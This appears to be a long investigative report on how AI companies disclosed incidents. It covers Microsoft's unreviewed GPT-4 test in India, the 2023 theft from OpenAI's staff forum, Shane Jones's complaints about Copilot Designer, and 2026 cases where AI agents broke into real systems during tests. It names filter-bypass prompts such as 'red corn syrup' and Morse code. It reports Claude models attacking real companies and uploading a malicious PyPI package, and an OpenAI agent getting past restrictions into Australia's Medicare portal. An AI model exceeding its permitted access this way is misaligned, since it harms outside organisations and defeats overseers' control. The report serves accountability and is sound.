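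### GPT-4 or ChatGPT, and which board?

The descriptions of what Microsoft tested in India do not agree with one another.

| Who gave the account | When | What was answering users in India |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | February 2023 | A chat feature based on earlier models |
| Kokotajlo | 4 June 2024 | GPT-4, as some employees believed |
| Microsoft, through Shaw | June 2024 | No OpenAI model |
| Microsoft, after its reversal | By 8 August 2024 | An early version of GPT-4, in a small flight |
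| The New Yorker | April 2026 | "an early version of ChatGPT" |
| Campbell | May 2026 | GPT-4 |

The New Yorker most likely referred to ChatGPT because its readers would recognise the name. Campbell named GPT-4 under oath, and Microsoft had no reason to admit to GPT-4 if the truth was milder. Mowshowitz also wrote GPT-4 when introducing the magazine's passage. The distinction matters because ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, ran on a weaker model than GPT-4 when it launched in November 2022. An early test of ChatGPT in India would have been much less serious, since it would have given a few people something that OpenAI was about to release to everyone.

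The word "board" has also caused confusion. When Kokotajlo said that the board had learned of the tests and failed to stop a wider release, he meant the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), which reviewed models. The board that Altman briefed for hours in December 2022 was OpenAI's board of directors, which could dismiss him and did so eleven months later. A reader who confuses the two will conclude that Toner and McCauley, who were directors, heard about the strange behaviour and did nothing. McCauley learned about the test in a conversation after a meeting, and there is no mention in the accounts of the DSB reporting it to the directors.

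The DSB was a joint panel of Microsoft and OpenAI, and Microsoft later boasted of it to the British government. Microsoft had therefore bypassed a review that it had helped to design. Warren and Trahan called the DSB "OpenAI's safety board", which makes it sound as if Microsoft had ignored a supplier's rule.

### Was this the model that insulted testers?

No published evidence shows which model wrote the insults that Deepa Gupta received in November 2022. An unreviewed GPT-4 is a plausible source, and Mowshowitz treats the Indian test and Sydney as a single story.

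The timing is consistent with the tests in India having used an early GPT-4. OpenAI had shown Microsoft its new model in the summer of 2022, so an early version was available by November. Sydney had been in tests in India for about two years by then, but the complaints of hostility that journalists later found cluster between November 2022 and January 2023. Something seems to have changed late in the year, and a new model is an obvious candidate. The replies also resemble those of the chatbot that Americans used in February 2023, which ran on GPT-4. Kokotajlo also said that the DSB first learned of the tests through reports of Bing's strange behaviour.

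But Microsoft called the flight small, so most people using Sydney in India were probably using a different model. Nobody has published the dates of the flight, and it could have ended before Gupta started using Sydney. Sydney's manner may also have come partly from Microsoft's instructions, which could have produced a similar tone in different models.

However, even a small flight could have produced many of the complaints about insults, so its size is weaker evidence than it looks. People rarely complain about a polite chatbot, so complaints come disproportionately from the model that behaves worst. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that the flight reached 5 per cent of Sydney's users in India. If the early GPT-4 was as likely to insult people as the older models, the chance that any given complaint came from the flight is also 5 per cent. If it was five times as likely, the chance rises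 to about 21 per cent. If it was twenty times as likely, the flight would have produced slightly more of these complaints than all the other users together.

It is somewhat more likely than not that Gupta was talking to the unreviewed model. If she was, the lack of a review did visible harm. The kind of adversarial testing that Microsoft described to the British government includes deliberately provoking a model, and Gupta's conversation suggests that modest provocation was enough to produce the replies she got. Reviewers might still have missed the problem, as the testers who examined Bing before its February launch apparently did. If Gupta was talking to an older model, Microsoft had two unrelated problems in India in the same year, and a review of GPT-4 would not have helped her.

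Mowshowitz goes further and writes that the test permanently affected later models by putting the idea of Sydney into the text they train on. Language models do learn from public writing about earlier chatbots. But the quoted complaints from India are a few forum posts, while Roose's conversation with Sydney ran on the front page of The New York Times and was widely repeated by other outlets. Nearly all the writing about Sydney came after the American launch, which by Microsoft's account followed extensive testing of both the model and the product. That writing would probably exist even if nobody in India had used the early GPT-4.

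### OpenAI's warning about Bing

Microsoft went ahead with that launch despite OpenAI's doubts. In June 2023 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had urged Microsoft to move slowly in building GPT-4 into Bing, because reducing the inaccurate and strange answers might take time. According to a news agency's summary in the Lokmat Times (2023), OpenAI had also warned of the risks of releasing a chatbot too early when it was built on an unreleased version of the model.

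According to Madhyamam's article, OpenAI also advised against the Indian test. No other account includes this, and the site has probably confused it with OpenAI's warning about the launch, which came a few months later. If the claim were right, OpenAI would have known of the test in advance and Microsoft would have overruled its partner. The claim is also hard to reconcile with the same article's report that nobody told OpenAI's leadership about the test.

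The Wall Street Journal's report doesn't explain how OpenAI knew that Bing would give strange answers. OpenAI's testers may have seen GPT-4 produce them. But if Kokotajlo was right, the DSB had already received reports of Bing behaving strangely in India, so OpenAI's members of the panel had examples from real users before Microsoft's launch. Microsoft also had members on the panel, which makes it harder to understand why Parakhin, who ran the product, called the behaviour "a genuine surprise" in February.

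## Why did OpenAI not disclose the 2023 theft of its internal discussions?

Early in 2023, a hacker broke into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details from a staff forum on the company's newest technology. The New York Times revealed this on 4 July 2024, citing two unnamed people. The fullest syndicated copy of its article is the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024). According to the article, the hacker learned something about how OpenAI designed its AI but did not reach the systems where the company builds and keeps it.

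The hacker stole discussions but no model weights, which are the numbers that training produces. A thief with enough computing power could use the weights to run a working copy of the model. Nobody has published what the discussions were about, but they came from a forum on OpenAI's newest technology, so they very likely dealt with GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023.

Executives were fairly open about the theft inside the company. They told staff at a meeting in April 2023 and reported it to the board, which was more than they had done about the GPT-4 test in India. Several hundred people could have known about the theft after that, but the public did not learn of it for at least another fourteen months. The full delay was longer, because somebody must have discovered the intrusion before the meeting.

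### The executives' two reasons

OpenAI's executives decided not to tell the public because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also thought the hacker was a private individual with "no known ties" to any foreign state, so they saw no threat to national security and did not contact the FBI or any other law enforcement agency.

The first reason appears to be true. Digital Trends reported that OpenAI considered notification unnecessary for that reason, which implies that a company owes disclosure only to those whose data it has lost.

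OpenAI had itself argued that details of its technology mattered to people other than its customers. Its technical report on GPT-4, published in March 2023, left out the model's size, architecture and training method, and cited safety as well as competition. A company that withholds such details for safety reasons cannot easily treat their theft as a private matter. OpenAI could reply that the stolen forum posts were fragments rather than a design document, and that may well be right, but outsiders cannot check.

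The second reason is weaker. "No known ties" means only that OpenAI's own investigation found none. The company could study its logs and perhaps work out who the hacker was, but it had little chance of learning whom the hacker talked to or sold things to. The FBI is much better at that. That the hacker was a private individual explains why the executives saw no emergency, but it doesn't explain why they never called the police, since breaking into a company's computers is a crime whoever does it.

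The hacker's lack of government backing is also less reassuring than it sounds. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, argued in *OpenAI's Undisclosed Security Breach* (2024) that if one individual could get in, better-funded attackers working for China or North Korea probably could too. Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative quoted by Techstrong, made the same point. The evidence does point that way, because a break-in by an amateur suggests weaker security than one by a professional would.

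A better reason for silence would have been that OpenAI was still fixing the security flaw, but neither source attributed that reason to the executives. It would also have stopped applying early, since OpenAI has said that it dealt with the incident before a particular employee joined in 2023.

### What the law required

OpenAI probably broke no breach notification law by not disclosing the theft. Most such laws exist so that people whose data has been stolen can protect themselves, for example by cancelling a card or changing a password. Whether a company must notify anyone usually depends on the type of data stolen, regardless of how valuable or dangerous the other stolen material is.

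| Rule | What triggered it | Why the forum theft fell outside it |
|---|---|---|
| California's breach notification law | A stranger obtains a resident's personal information, such as a name with a bank account number, or an email address with its password | Posts about technology rarely contain any of this |
| The EU's General Data Protection Regulation | A breach of personal data that may put people at risk | A staff forum in San Francisco held little or no data that it protected |
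| The US Securities and Exchange Commission's rule for listed companies | A cybersecurity incident important enough to matter to investors | OpenAI was a private company, and the rule dates from July 2023 |
| The US Federal Trade Commission's amended Safeguards Rule | A breach of unencrypted information about at least 500 customers of a financial firm other than a bank | OpenAI was not a financial firm, and the amendment dates from October 2023 |

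As Techstrong explained, OpenAI was free not to disclose the theft because it was a private company, but a listed company would also have had plenty of freedom in April 2023. The rule that gives listed companies four business days to disclose a material incident did not yet exist. Even under that rule, the four days begin only when the company itself decides that the incident is material, and many companies would decide that the theft of some forum posts was not. The Federal Trade Commission's amendment, which Techstrong suggested might be a sign of change for OpenAI, covers businesses such as mortgage lenders and would have made no difference.

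Stealing trade secrets is a federal crime in the United States, but the victim has no general duty to report it. Congress had passed a law in 2022 to make operators of critical infrastructure, such as power and water companies, report serious intrusions, but the agency in charge had not yet written the detailed rules.

Data breach laws required a company to notify every affected customer if a few thousand passwords were stolen, but they did not require it to tell anyone about the theft of a method for training a more powerful model. Legislators had written these laws with identity theft in mind, years before anyone thought a foreign government might want an AI company's research notes.

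### Aschenbrenner's memo

Some OpenAI employees who heard about the breach worried that China or another adversary could steal technology that might one day endanger American security, and they asked how seriously the company took the problem.

The best known of these critics is Leopold Aschenbrenner. In 2023 he joined OpenAI's new superalignment team, which was looking for ways to control AI systems much smarter than people (Goldman, 2025). He gave his side of the story in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, published on 4 June 2024.

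Aschenbrenner said he wrote an internal memo in 2023 in which he called OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or key algorithmic secrets. He showed it to some colleagues and a couple of leaders, who mostly found it helpful. A few weeks later "a major security incident occurred", and he sent the memo to a couple of board members. The directors apparently pressed management about security. Within days he learned that the leadership was very unhappy with him, and human resources gave him an official warning. He said an HR employee told him that worrying about espionage by the Chinese Communist Party was racist and unconstructive.

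OpenAI fired him for leaking in April 2024. By his account, the leak was a brainstorming document on safety and security that he had shared with three outside researchers for comment, after removing a reference to a future computing cluster. When he asked what was confidential in it, the company pointed to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence (AI that can do anything a human brain can) by 2027 or 2028. He replied that OpenAI had already published a four-year planning horizon. He also said the company told him that his earlier warning over the memo was "the reason this is a firing and not a warning".

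OpenAI's spokeswoman, Liz Bourgeois, told the Times that the company appreciated the concerns he had raised and that "this did not lead to his separation". Morris (2024), in *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases*, cited a report in The Information alleging that he had leaked information to journalists, which is a more serious charge than sharing a document with researchers. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* also draws on The Information but mentions only confidential information and doesn't name a recipient.

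The two accounts of the dismissal can be partly reconciled. Aschenbrenner does not deny that the leak was the formal charge. He says he was dismissed for it, instead of being reprimanded again, because of the warning already on his file. OpenAI could believe that his concerns played no part if it welcomed the memo's contents but regarded its delivery to the directors as a breach of procedure. As Patel remarked in the interview, that would be an odd view of a board whose job was to oversee the company.

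His account is detailed, and for a month OpenAI did not publicly contradict it. The company did not comment for Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*. In *OpenAI #8*, Zvi Mowshowitz noted that OpenAI had not replied after more than a week. He interpreted the firing as retaliation but warned that only one side had spoken. I would not put much weight on the silence, since employers often refuse to discuss why they fired someone.

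The memo probably counted against Aschenbrenner, but he had other conflicts with the leadership. He had not signed the staff letter demanding that the board resign after it dismissed Altman, and The Decoder described him as an ally of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had taken part in the dismissal. Aschenbrenner admitted that he had not always been diplomatic. One current OpenAI researcher told Goldman that Aschenbrenner's willingness to annoy his superiors was alarming. SecurityWeek's *Hacker Stole Secrets From OpenAI* (2024) concluded that OpenAI more likely fired him over the memo than over a leak, but its evidence was the same podcast.

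### Was the podcast about the same breach?

The Times wrote that Aschenbrenner had "alluded to the breach" on the podcast. If so, the first public reference to the forum theft was in that interview, on 4 June 2024, thirty days before the Times article.

The dates make it doubtful that the incident that followed Aschenbrenner's memo was the forum theft. Aschenbrenner said OpenAI fired him just before his "cliff", when an employee's first shares vest, usually a year after joining. Since he left in April 2024, he probably arrived no earlier than April 2023. He wrote the memo after that, and the incident came some weeks later. But the forum theft happened early in 2023, and executives told the staff about it in April. Bourgeois said it was something "we addressed and shared with our board before he joined the company".

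On the other side, the Times had two sources who knew about the theft, and it reported the connection without hedging. Bourgeois also answered as if his criticisms concerned this incident, although she was replying to reporters who had already connected the two. He may have learned of the theft late and misremembered the order of events. According to a footnote to Patel's transcript, an earlier hyperlink at that point in the text led to the wrong incident, but the footnote does not identify the right one.

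He was more likely talking about a different incident. If so, the Times article was the first public sign of the forum theft, and OpenAI had another security incident in 2023 that at least one employee considered major. Even if he meant the forum theft, listeners could not have learned much about it, because he gave no date and did not say what had been taken.

Press coverage made the link look firmer than it was. The Times wrote that he sent his memo "after the breach", but every memo he wrote at OpenAI came after the breach. Morris went further and wrote that the breach "led" him to write it. Business Insider's *OpenAI's latest reputation problem* (2024) said the memo described the incident, though by his own account he wrote it before the incident. The article also mistakenly called him a former board member.

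Another syndicated copy of the Times article, The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), lacks both the statement that executives informed the board and the end of Bourgeois's reply. Someone who read only that copy could reasonably conclude that the directors first heard of the theft from Aschenbrenner.

### Was the silence defensible?

Steve Benton, an executive at the security company Anomali, told Techstrong that other breaches were almost certainly going undisclosed. He called it commercial reality that organisations protecting their reputations "will live within the bounds of what they are obliged to disclose". Neither of the Times's sources mentioned reputation as a motive, but news of a break-in would have embarrassed OpenAI just as businesses were deciding whether to trust it with their data.

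OpenAI's silence can be defended on grounds other than custom. No outsider needed to change a password or secure a computer because of the theft, whereas the organisations that OpenAI's agents broke into in 2026 did. SecurityWeek called the breach relatively insignificant, assuming it was no worse than OpenAI had told its staff. The technology of the time was also not very dangerous. Daniela Amodei, president of the rival developer Anthropic, told the Times in June 2024 that the theft of her company's latest AI would probably not do great harm to society. If the theft of a whole model would not do great harm, the theft of some conversations about one a year earlier presumably did not either.

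Jack Berkowitz, the chief data officer of Securiti AI, took the opposite view: "They are not obligated to report, but boy you should." Berkowitz and most of the other critics in Techstrong's article worked for companies that sell security products or advice and benefit when customers worry about break-ins. But their argument doesn't depend on their motives. If OpenAI had disclosed the theft, other AI developers could have checked their own messaging systems for the same weakness, and officials trying to judge whether AI companies could protect their work from foreign spies would have had a real case to consider.

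Another of Techstrong's interviewees, Rich Wilding of the firm Co-Created, said that OpenAI's situation was not unique to AI and mentioned recent intrusions at AT&T, AutoZone and Snowflake. Those intrusions became public largely because they involved data about customers or employees. They show that break-ins are common but are poor evidence that failing to disclose one is harmless.

OpenAI's strongest case was for not telling the public in the first weeks, and its weakest was for not telling the FBI. It could have reported the theft to investigators confidentially without embarrassing itself, and doing so would have tested the belief behind the executives' second reason. Once it had fixed the flaw, OpenAI could also have published a short notice that left out the stolen details. The Center for AI Policy went further, concluding that companies like OpenAI could not be trusted to admit their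 mistakes and that Congress should therefore make notification compulsory. One undisclosed breach is weak evidence for such a general conclusion. A better argument for compulsory notification is that executives have a conflict of interest when they decide in private whether a theft from their own company matters to the country.

### After the article

OpenAI acknowledged the incident in Bourgeois's reply in the Times, so the public learned of it and the company confirmed it at the same time. Microsoft, by contrast, had at first denied the GPT-4 test in India a month earlier. OpenAI then told Business Insider that it had "identified and fixed" the security issue, that the hacker had not affected any source code repositories, and that the hacker was a private individual without government affiliation. That last phrase is firmer than "no known ties", though it may be the reporter's wording.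 The company did not publicly explain how the hacker got in or what the stolen discussions contained.

The article led to no obvious changes. OpenAI had recently formed a Safety and Security Committee and appointed Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency, to the committee and to the company's board. It took both steps before 4 July, when the article was published, so neither was a response to the publicity.

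Five U.S. senators cited the Times report in a letter to Altman on 22 July 2024. They asked whether employees had raised concerns about cybersecurity, and how OpenAI planned to stop criminals or foreign adversaries from stealing its models, research or intellectual property. None of their twelve numbered questions was about why the company had kept the theft quiet or whether it would disclose any future theft.

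OpenAI did disclose a later intrusion in which it found no theft of customer data. In *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack*, dated 13 May 2026, OpenAI reported that malicious code hidden in a widely used software library had infected two employees' devices. The attackers had taken a small number of credentials from internal code repositories, and the company had hired an outside firm to investigate. OpenAI could hardly have kept this intrusion private, even though its reasoning in 2023 would have allowed it to, because the affected repositories also held the certificates that prove an OpenAI app is genuine. The company had to replace those certificates, and everyone who used its Mac apps needed to install an update by 12 June.

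## What happened to the complaints about Copilot Designer inside Microsoft?

Shane Jones reported faults in Copilot Designer that any user could have found, unlike the forum theft. By late 2023 the tool ran on DALL-E 3, which OpenAI had released that October, and its Android app was rated "E for Everyone".

Jones was a principal software engineering lead who had worked at Microsoft for about six years. His job involved AI products for retail customers, according to a long version of the Associated Press report in The Durango Herald. He did not work on the image generator and tested it in his spare time, as The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator* (2024) noted, but CNN described this kind of testing as part of his work. The difference matters because Jones had to find somebody willing to take his results, whereas a hired tester has a team waiting for them.

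### From the first report to the deleted letter

Around the end of November 2023, Jones found a way past some of the guardrails meant to stop DALL-E 3 from making harmful images. He told his managers on 1 December, and they told him to also file a report in Microsoft's internal system for security incidents. The security staff replied the same day that they monitored Microsoft's network and user accounts, that the problem he reported did not seem to affect either, and that he should try OpenAI's website. Then they closed the case. Jones gave the text of this reply to GeekWire, a Seattle news site, whose article *Microsoft AI engineer says company thwarted attempt to expose DALL-E 3 safety* is the best source for the dates in early December.

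Jones reported the problem to OpenAI on 9 December and heard nothing. On 14 December he published an open letter on LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, urging OpenAI's directors to suspend DALL-E 3, and promptly told Microsoft. His manager replied that the legal department demanded he delete the letter immediately and would email him its reasons. Jones deleted the letter, but the email didn't come. He described all this in *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns* (2024), a letter to a committee of Microsoft's board, to which he attached his earlier letters.

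| Date | What Jones did | What came back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 December 2023 | Reported the bypass to his managers and to the security incident system | Security staff closed the case that day and pointed him to OpenAI |
| 9 December | Reported it on OpenAI's website | Nothing |
| 14 December | Published an open letter to OpenAI's directors | Microsoft's lawyers demanded that he delete it |
| 30 January 2024 | Wrote to three members of Congress and Washington State's attorney general | Both companies told reporters that his technique did not work; Senate staff met him in February |
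| 14 February | Posted on an internal Microsoft forum | More than 70,000 views, but the product stayed on the market |
| 6 March | Wrote to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and Microsoft's board | The FTC confirmed receipt |

Only Jones has described the takedown. He told senators and Microsoft's board about it, the board could easily have checked his account, and Microsoft did not dispute it in its reply to GeekWire. The legal department's reasons remain unknown. A company can properly ask an employee not to publicise an unfixed security hole, but the letter did not explain how the bypass worked. The lawyers may have objected to an employee publicly attacking a partner's product. Jones suspected they wanted to prevent bad press.

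Jones also asked Microsoft's board to investigate whether the lawyers had interfered with OpenAI's directors. Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board and could have passed the letter on, but Jones never learned whether it did. The accusation still seems too strong, because he could write to the directors privately even after the LinkedIn post was deleted, though the deletion did keep everyone else from reading what he had written.

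### The dispute over the bypass

In late January 2024, sexual deepfakes of the singer Taylor Swift spread across the internet. According to 404 Media's *Microsoft Closes Loophole That Created AI Porn of Taylor Swift*, they came from the message board 4chan and a Telegram channel where people were using Microsoft Designer to make such pictures. Jones told the lawmakers in his letter of 30 January that he had been worried about this type of abuse. GeekWire obtained the letter with the deleted LinkedIn text attached, so the text became public again after 47 days.

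Microsoft answered that it had investigated and that Jones's techniques "did not bypass our safety filters" in any of its image generators. It said it had recommended that he use its "robust internal reporting channels" so that it could test his concerns before he went public. OpenAI said it had investigated as soon as it received the report and reached the same conclusion. Jones replied that he had used the internal channel, and quoted the message closing his case.

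The companies may have been right about the technique, but outsiders cannot test it because nobody has published it. The security staff closed the case because they thought it was outside their remit, and their message gives no sign that they tested anything. If Microsoft investigated, it did so elsewhere or later, and it apparently did not tell Jones the result. On the evening of 30 January, he said that nobody from the company had contacted him to discuss his concerns. Employees have much less reason to write to the Senate if they learn within a week that they are mistaken, and why.

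The two sides may also have meant different things by "bypass". In late 2023 an artist, Josh McDuffie, got the same Microsoft tool to produce violent pictures of politicians by asking for "red corn syrup" instead of blood. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft Bing Image Creator generates images of politicians' mangled heads*, he and Geoffrey Fowler, a Washington Post journalist, reported this through Microsoft's ordinary feedback forms and got no answer for weeks. Both then submitted it to Microsoft's reward program for finding flaws in its AI products. Microsoft rejected the submissions because the trick, although it worked, did not meet its definition of a security vulnerability. The company had designed these channels for reports of break-ins, not of disturbing pictures.

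### The prompt "car accident"

Jones's letters of December and January were about getting around safeguards and about the violent images DALL-E 3 could make. His internal post of 14 February added the complaint that Copilot Designer produced offensive images for people who had not asked for them. The prompt "car accident" had given him a woman in underwear kneeling in front of a car, and several more women in lingerie. The prompt "pro choice" routinely produced alarming images. Engadget's *Microsoft engineer who raised concerns about Copilot image creator pens letter* mentions demons and infants among them.

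Some of his other examples are less persuasive. For instance, the tool drew teenagers with realistic assault rifles, but his prompt had asked for teenagers with assault rifles. He also wrote that the tool did "a pretty good job" of catching widespread gun violence and blood.

On 6 March he took the complaint about harmless prompts to Lina Khan, chair of the FTC, the American consumer protection agency. He added that the tool produced images of underage drinking and drug use, political bias, conspiracy theories and misused trademarks. CNBC was the first to report the letters, and its journalists recreated nearly every scenario he described, according to Engadget.

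This complaint was stronger than the one about bypassing the filter. Someone who works out how to trick a filter usually wants the picture, and Microsoft can answer that its rules forbid such use. It gave Fowler a similar answer, saying that some people would use the technology "in ways that were not intended". But a child who types "car accident" for a school project on road safety is using the tool as intended. Rules of conduct can't protect that child, and parents can't take precautions against a risk they don't know about. So when Microsoft refused to withdraw the product, Jones asked for a warning inside it and an age rating of "Mature 17+".

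He also pointed to Microsoft's Super Bowl advertisement for Copilot, which used the slogan "Anyone. Anywhere. Any device." The slogan seems to be about availability more than safety. The "E for Everyone" rating is better evidence that Microsoft presented the tool as suitable for children.

### Whether the companies already knew

Jones told the FTC that Microsoft and OpenAI had both known about the unrequested sexual images before DALL-E 3 came out. As evidence, he cited a passage from OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card*, a public report on the model's risks and safeguards dated 3 October 2023. OpenAI acknowledged there that harmless prompts could occasionally lead to suggestive pictures, especially of women. One example was a prompt for a person enjoying a picnic in a park.

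The passage is about an early version of the model, and Jones did not mention that OpenAI then added a program that checks each finished image. If the program classifies an image as sexual, the system runs the request again with a flag that steers the model away from such images. OpenAI reported that the problem then fell to 0.7 per cent on a set of prompts chosen to provoke it.

That figure is for OpenAI's system, and Microsoft's product could have performed worse with the same model. In ChatGPT, GPT-4 rewrites each request before it reaches DALL-E 3 and can block it. Jones himself said that ChatGPT's safeguards already dealt with many of Copilot Designer's problems, as O'Brien (2024) reported in *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery*. If he was right, Microsoft looks worse, because its partner had already found a workable remedy, but his original demand that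 OpenAI suspend DALL-E 3 in its own products too also looks excessive.

### Were these just rare outputs?

Jones sent the board a link to more than 200 troubling images from three months of testing, but his letters do not state how many requests it took to get them. If it took a thousand, the rate would be a scandalous 20 per cent, but if it took a hundred thousand, the rate would be 0.2 per cent. He also chose which prompts to report, and a sceptic could say that a determined tester will find something horrible in any image generator.

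Journalists' own tests only partly support the sceptic. CNBC mostly repeated scenarios that Jones had supplied, so its results show that the faults were repeatable but reveal little about how often ordinary users met them. When a Windows Central writer asked for an automobile accident, none of the pictures contained the sexualised women that CNBC had got from a similar prompt. Avram Piltch was also looking for faults, but he needed only a two-word phrase of his own, "Jewish boss", to get antisemitic stereotypes in almost every picture over several attempts, as he wrote in Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft engineer begs FTC to stop Copilot's offensive image generator*.

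Even a low rate matters in a product for children. If thirty pupils enter ten prompts each, and 0.7 per cent of prompts lead to a sexualised picture, the chance that at least one pupil sees such a picture is about 88 per cent. Ordinary prompts should produce fewer of these pictures than the ones OpenAI had picked for being difficult, but at a tenth of that rate the chance is still about 19 per cent. The sceptic's objection is a fair answer to Jones's demand that Microsoft withdraw the tool, but a poor reason for refusing to add a warning or change the age rating, since either would have been easy for Microsoft.

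### The internal channels

When the March letters became news, Microsoft repeated that it had recommended its internal channels to Jones. By then he had used at least four: his managers, the security incident system, the Office of Responsible AI and the internal forum. He had also met senior managers responsible for Copilot Designer.

Jones told the board that these processes were "confusing, inconsistent, and immature". The Office of Responsible AI took reports through an email address that forwarded to five employees. People who wrote to it got no tracking number and did not know when to expect an answer. A senior leader for Copilot Designer told Jones that the office did not forward reports about the product to the product team. If that was accurate, an employee could report a fault as Microsoft advised without the engineers ever hearing about it. Deepa Gupta's complaint about Sydney had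 similarly gone to a support agent who did not recognise the product.

Jones said that the product team received more than 1,000 complaints a day, and that people had told him it lacked the resources to investigate them all. His account is second-hand, and Microsoft has not published figures. A team in that position would struggle to pick out one engineer's report, however serious, unless someone was assigned to look for serious ones.

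Jones wanted Microsoft to copy its own cybersecurity operation, where staff follow a report from arrival to resolution. Two years later, Microsoft said in its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* that it had an incident response programme ready for AI systems that fall short or that people misuse.

### What changed after the letters

The Decoder reported that by 8 March, two days after the letters became news, Copilot was blocking the prompts "pro choice", "pro life" and "four twenty" (slang for cannabis). It also blocked requests for images of children or teenagers playing assassins with assault rifles, and displayed a warning that users could lose access after repeated violations. Microsoft told CNBC that it was continuously monitoring the system and adding controls.

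Jones had named "pro choice" and the rifle prompt in his internal post three weeks earlier. Microsoft's engineers may already have been working on changes, but the timing suggests that the company responded faster to press coverage than to Jones. This fits its behaviour in the preceding months, when it tightened Designer after 404 Media reported on the celebrity deepfakes and answered Fowler only once he wrote as a journalist.

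The changes blocked particular words more than they altered what the model tended to produce. Users could no longer request a picture of a "pro life" person, even for innocent purposes. But CNBC could still generate images of gory car crashes, and the prompt "automobile accident" still produced images of women in revealing clothes. Windows Central's *Microsoft censors Copilot following employee whistleblowing* describes a test in which the tool rejected "automobile accident" but accepted it when the writer rephrased it as a polite question.

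Microsoft never took Copilot Designer off the market. The FTC confirmed that it had received the letter but declined to comment further, according to The Star's *Microsoft staffer warns regulators about harmful AI content* (2024). AIWI's *Shane Jones*, a later case study by an organisation that supports whistleblowers in the AI industry, found no public information on whether the FTC or Microsoft's board had acted on any of Jones's requests, though either could have done so privately.

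Jones kept his job. OpenAI, which had not answered his first report, eventually met with him to discuss his concerns. It later publicly thanked him for finding that users could get forbidden pictures by writing prompts in Morse code.

### What outsiders could not see

The two complaints have different disclosure delays. Jones reported the bypass on 1 December 2023, and the first news report, by GeekWire, came 60 days later. The earliest dated document in which he describes the "car accident" pictures is his post of 14 February 2024, 21 days before CNBC's report, although he had already sent some images of that kind to the Office of Responsible AI. If the two are counted as one complaint that became widely known in March, the delay is 96 days. All three delays are much shorter than the seventeen months or more for the GPT-4 test in India.

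Piltch published offensive pictures from Microsoft's tool in early January. An engineer had reported a related problem a month earlier, and security staff had closed his case the same day. A reader of Piltch's article could still reasonably have assumed that Microsoft was hearing about such problems for the first time.

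## How long did outsiders wait to learn of the AI agent break-ins of 2026?

AI agents run commands, open websites and write code to complete tasks. An agent can enter a real system when a test environment that should be sealed has a working internet connection, or when the agent finds a restricted page during ordinary research and bypasses the restriction.

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 set off most of the later disclosures. It happened during OpenAI's cybersecurity tests of several models with reduced safeguards, and OpenAI attributed it mainly to an unreleased research model. OpenAI announced the break-in on 21 July, so the public waited less than three weeks, although one OpenAI team had seen agents reach the internet without permission in late May. Other incidents from that spring and summer took months to become public.

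### Anthropic searches its logs

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began searching its own test logs on Thursday 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. That day it found transcripts in which Claude seemed to have reached the internet, and it halted all its cybersecurity tests. By the next day it had identified three incidents among 141,006 test runs. On Monday 27 July it notified Irregular, the contractor whose test environments it had been using, and the organisations whose systems Claude had entered. It was still trying to reach one of those organisations when it published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July.

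All three incidents came from capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a mock network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to the instructions, Claude had no internet access, but it did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, one of which belonged to a security company. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it found evidence that the target was real.

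The earliest of these incidents happened in April, so it had gone unnoticed for twelve to sixteen weeks. Anthropic then took one week to tell the public.

A fourth incident happened earlier, in January, when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems during another of these exercises. The July search had left out the batch of transcripts that contained it. Anthropic found the batch in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and disclosed the incident on 9 September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. By then the company had widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An automatic filter picked out 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and the review found no further cases of similar or worse severity.

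### The Medicare portal

OpenAI's agent got into the Medicare portal between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian time. (Prime Minister Anthony Albanese gave the date as 18 June, which it still was in California.) The internal agent lacked the usual safeguards and had been assigned to research medical spending. According to Information Age, it first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then retrieved both public and non-public data from the Medicare statistics service.

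OpenAI's security team had documented the break-in by 12 August, but the company waited another 29 days before telling anyone in Australia. At 2.42 am on 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for cybersecurity tip-offs from the public. The email described a "security vulnerability" that an OpenAI model had found and used to read parts of internal program files and create a small test file. OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that patients' records had been accessed, and offered a briefing.

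Nobody at the agency read the email for almost 36 hours. Staff opened it on Friday afternoon during a daily check of the inbox, began checking the claim on Monday, and confirmed the security hole on Tuesday 15 September. The prime minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator did not hear about it until nine days after the email arrived. Services Australia first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that draws on the Guardian's reporting. Hollingworth (2026) reported in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* that Albanese made the breach public in a speech at the United Nations on 24 September, Australian time.

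The public learned of the break-in after 97 days. OpenAI did not notice it for up to 54 days, then knew about it for at least 29 days before the victim did. The Australian government accounted for most of the delay in the last 14 days.

OpenAI probably lengthened that last part of the wait by writing to a tip-off inbox. Strangers normally use such an inbox to report flaws, but OpenAI was reporting a break-in by its own model and had much better contacts. Bot Mutiny noted that Richard Marles met Sam Altman earlier in September, while Marles was acting prime minister, and said afterwards that Altman had not mentioned the breach. Altman may not have known about it.

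### The wiki and OpenAI's list of 19

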